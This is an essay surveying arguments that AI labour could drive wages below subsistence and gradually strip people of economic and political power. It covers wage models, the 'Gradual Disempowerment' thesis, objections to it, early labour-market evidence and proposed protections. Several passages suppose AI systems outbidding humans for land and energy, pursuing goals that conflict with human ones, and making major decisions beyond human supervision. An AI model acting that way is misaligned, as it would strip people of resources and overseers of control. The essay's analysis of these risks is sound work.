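In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by 37 percent, because the amount of land stays the same. Productivity would then have to rise by 58 percent to restore wages to their original level.

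Barnett thinks technology could outpace this effect for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His guess, which does not come from the model, is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

In the past, wages had a floor because workers who could not afford food died, and the resulting labour shortage raised pay. AI workers would remove that floor if they could run on less than a person needs, which in Tilman's terms means having the lower R*.

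### Four ways to escape the ceiling

Smith's main reply is that chips will stay scarce. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI, so using it for low-value work will always be wasteful. This is true only if demand grows faster than the supply of chips. If a company can build and run another copy for 10 cents an hour, it will keep adding copies as long as any job pays more than that, and competition will push the hourly price towards 10 cents.

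Smith's argument is stronger when he points out how hard chips are to make. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, so companies cannot simply turn more energy into more chips. If they ever could, he warns, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Something similar happened to horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things. After motor vehicles arrived, the city land and human labour that went into keeping horses were worth more in other uses.

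The ceiling also does not apply where customers specifically want a person. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples. It adds that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees enough such jobs for everyone who wants one.

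These jobs also need customers with money. People who live by cutting one another's hair still have to buy food from whoever owns the farmland, so at least some owners of land or AI systems must want human service. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok expects such demand because people will control the wealth that AI creates and will spend it on human pursuits.

People who own shares in AI companies, chips or land would have an income even if their labour were worth nothing, and the low cost of AI labour might raise their profits. People who own no such assets would need public transfers, such as a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. Barnett also mentions charity. He stresses that his forecast is about wages and that people could live well without them.

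Ownership and transfers could prevent starvation under almost any assumption about AI's abilities, because neither requires people to be useful. But people would lose their economic role, and their income would depend on governments and courts continuing to protect it.

### Why losing an economic role might cost people control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and courts might not continue to do so. Jan Kulveit gives a short version of the argument in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*: civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are extremely useful to it. The full argument has six steps:

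1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
3. As AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken.
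4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, such as addictive products. AI can pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Lost influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the profits on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not be able to secure even basic necessities.

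Competition drives the process, as in Hendrycks's argument, and affects countries as well as companies. A country that keeps human officers in charge may fear a rival that does not. The process can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its user asks.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence for the claim about governments. A government funded by oil needs taxes less, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments can act more independently of their citizens. But even dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI surveillance and weapons could remove this limit on their power.

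Culture is limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruins the societies that adopt it has usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers, it could do much more harm before it died out.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. This second outcome is close to the competitive exclusion in Gause's tubes, except that the weaker competitor is driven out by high prices rather than hunger.

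Transfers would prevent absolute disempowerment while they lasted, but could make it harder for people to keep political control. A government that pays everyone's income has power over its citizens, who have less to withhold from it.

### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he does not think this would disempower everyone. People own the AI systems, so they would receive the income. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them, and competition between AI workers might leave them little to save. He expects power to concentrate in a group of owners and officials small enough to coordinate. If the group's AI advisers were honest, the advisers would warn it before it lost control.

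Davidson therefore thinks the argument is most convincing when it involves either badly designed AI or a few people gaining power over the rest. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people want and yet everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is an important correction to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, since a small group might keep it, but people outside that group would lose control in either case.

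In the comments, one of the paper's authors replies that property is secure only while a state enforces it. He also distinguishes formal from real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another reply is that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, which they could not do if their labour were worthless.

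A commenter objects that the example of British kings losing power is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, another king was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate.

Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, prefers the example of the English aristocracy. He says in an interview with Robert Wiblin that aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee a share in new ones. But many aristocrats remained rich, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

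Davidson also thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further, arguing that the scenario underestimates resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition and political conflict. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so major upheaval could come before AI can replace them.

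Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition and lobbying to weaken it. Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but people could still lose the conflict. They have the most leverage while employers still need their labour and governments still need their taxes, because a strike by workers whom AI has already replaced would not stop production. The time a gradual process gives people to act is therefore most useful early on, when the danger is also hardest to prove.

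### What the labour market shows so far

Workers in the United States received 52.8 percent of business income in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

AI cannot explain most of the decline. Labour's share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Crosby gives 63.9 percent for early 2000, so most of the fall since then came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. These figures also complicate Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, though they use a different series.

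Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output doubles while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 percent, total pay rises by 67 percent.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

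The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education, and part of it began before generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study of individual companies in which those that adopted AI similarly slowed their hiring of junior staff.

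Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. This is compatible with the payroll findings, because graduates who cannot find work in an exposed occupation may take a job in another.

The best evidence that AI can help workers without displacing them comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours, and compared changes over time between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, and many had taken on new tasks, such as checking what AI produced. But two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not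 changed average earnings or hours by more than 2 percent. Because the productivity gains are self-reported, the study does not establish how much output rose.

Using data up to 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that US sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs (cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Growing sectors may have been quicker to adopt AI, so this association does not prove that AI created the jobs.

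Studies that find AI has had no effect on employment may not be very informative while people still use it for a small part of their work. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that US workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. The workers said it saved them only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs to match all the time saved, the effect would have been too small for many studies to detect.

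Meng and Chen tested this by reworking two US comparisons that had found no clear decline. In one, the data were consistent with a loss of up to roughly 0.39 hours of employment for every hour of AI use. If all the time saved had turned into job losses, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 hours per hour of use, so the comparison could not rule that out. The calculation assumes that AI affects employment the same way in every occupation, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

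None of these studies measures control or the risk of extinction. People could lose their economic role and still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking control by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

The current figures are also not enough to predict wages under much more capable AI. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Rising pay today would therefore be consistent with either a later collapse or people keeping well-paid work.

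### Whether AI would leave the Earth to people

People might not need to compete with AI if the two used different resources. Bardi hopes for this because a solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 after losses. He also estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is suitable for people but too cloudy or too far from the equator to be good for solar power.

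He compares the boundary to a treeline, above which trees cannot grow and grass survives without their shade. Unlike trees above the treeline, solar panels still work in cloudy places, though less well. Better sites in space explain why AI systems would go there first, but not why they would never return for the remaining sites.

The condition for coexistence shows that Bardi's argument also depends on how many AI systems there would be on the ground. Suppose that the Earth could feed 10 billion people if they had it to themselves, and that each of these systems takes up a tenth of the land needed to feed one person. People could survive if the number of systems levelled off below 100 billion. At 10 billion systems, for example, there would be room for 9 billion people.

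Moving into space reduces the overlap, but it also lets the total number of AI systems grow enormously. If there were 10 trillion systems, people would keep nine-tenths of their food supply if 0.1 percent of the systems stayed on the ground, and none of it if 1 percent did. A large enough population can therefore exclude people even if almost all of it lives in space.

AI systems would have reasons to keep some presence on Earth. Bardi notes that they need copper, gold and other minerals, which geological processes have concentrated in the Earth's crust. Lifting these into orbit takes a lot of energy, so AI systems might prefer to mine asteroids or the Moon, but nobody knows whether suitable deposits exist there. People would also need enough land to live on until operating in space takes fewer resources than operating on Earth. Without that land, they could starve before resources in orbit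 become abundant.

Even if Bardi is right, people would lose a great deal. He expects them to live in the temperate and polar regions, with few minerals left to mine, a smaller population and perhaps simpler technology. They would avoid extinction and run their own affairs, but AI systems would decide what happened in the rest of the solar system.

### Protection by law and by design

The Lotka-Volterra equations don't allow for a population that deliberately leaves food for a weaker competitor. People often do this, for example when they set aside a forest for gorillas. A law could reserve farmland and energy for people, no matter how much more an AI company offered for those resources. Smith favours limiting the land and energy that data centres use. He thinks most governments would step in before AI starved their citizens.

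Ordinary property law might not be enough to protect people from a much richer competitor. Smith notes that farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short. Historians also think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. In both cases, markets sent local resources to richer people elsewhere. To protect people, the law would have to guarantee them the resources themselves or an income that kept pace with prices.

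To guarantee people an income that depends less on each year's government budget, Davidson proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone a share of the money and require them to invest it. They could spend the returns but not the original sum, though they would still need a state that protected their investments. Duvenaud's proposals, as summarised by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, include regulating AI and strengthening people's ability to organise and advocate for themselves.

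Developers could also try to build AI systems that value people for their own sake. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people survive because it shares their values. They question whether it is plausible, partly because AI systems may form goals that conflict with human ones. Bardi is more hopeful and thinks a superior intelligence must be merciful by nature. Humans' treatment of the other great apes gives that idea only mixed support, since people protect mountain gorillas but have brought every nonhuman great ape species close to extinction.

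An AI system would not have to care much about people to keep them alive. If AI systems used 1,000 times as much energy as people do now, supplying everyone at today's level would take about 0.1 percent of that energy. Caring this little might not be enough if the system preferred to use the same resources for something else. One of Davidson's commenters raises the possibility that it would rather simulate the best moments in human history.

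Competition could also reduce AI systems' kindness to people, even if that kindness takes few resources, as Hendrycks fears. Suppose one AI system reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while another spends 1 percent of its gains on people and grows by 9.9 percent. The first system would be about 10 percent larger after a century and 2.5 times as large after a thousand years. A tax that took the same 1 percent from both would remove this advantage, as long as someone could make the first system pay it.
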